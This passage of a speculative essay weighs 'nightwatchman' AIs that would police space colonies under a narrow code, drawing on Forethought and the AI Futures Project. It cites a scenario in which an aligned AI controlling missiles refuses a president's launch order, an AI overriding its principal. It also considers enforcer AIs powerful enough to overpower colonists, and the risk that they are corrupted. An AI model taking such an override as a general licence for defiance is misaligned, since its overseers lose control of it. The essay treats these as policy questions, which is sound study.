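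The best number of designs therefore depends on which danger is worse. If physics allows vacuum decay, one bad design may destroy everything, so it is better to use a single, exhaustively tested design. If it doesn't, the worst outcome is probably nightwatchmen that tyrannise everyone, and ten designs are far safer than one. This is a good reason to find out whether vacuum decay is possible before anyone leaves.

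### Whether a narrow code is enough protection

Forethought accepts that a future under a nightwatchman would be worth less to people who value privacy or self-determination for its own sake. It also thinks nobody should trust a present-day government with such powers, since the government could use tools for finding terrorists to find dissidents too. Its main reply is that the nightwatchman would enforce a narrow code. It would look very hard for attempts to destroy the universe, less hard for unpaid taxes, and not at all for blasphemy.

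The AI Futures Project relies on a similar limit for governments on Earth. As Astral Codex Ten explains, once people are certain their AIs are fully aligned, they give the AIs only the "sovereignty layer". The American president still makes policy, but if he attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

However narrow its code, the nightwatchman must be strong enough to overpower a whole star system before it can enforce even one rule. If it misreads the code or somebody corrupts it, the colonists cannot resist. Alexander's UniGov had the same problem, although its soldiers could at least mutiny.

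Forethought seems to see this, because it says it would probably oppose the nightwatchmen if it turns out to be impossible to prove that an AI will enforce the narrow code and do nothing else. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI with that guarantee. Avi Parrack, whom Forethought quotes, likewise imagines very capable but verifiably restrained systems, provided researchers first develop a strong science of intelligence.

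But Forethought also rejects letting colonists set off and govern themselves entirely, so without the guarantees, its position leaves little choice but to stay in the solar system for now. Staying would be much less of a hardship than it sounds. One reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested multiplying everyone's resources by ten, seeing what goes wrong, and then doing it again. Each person would reach their full share of the Sun's output only after about seven more rounds.

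People would learn a great deal from this about how communities behave when they are suddenly rich, but less about what a colony does after a million years of drifting away from everyone else. They could still punish offenders, because light crosses the inner solar system in minutes.
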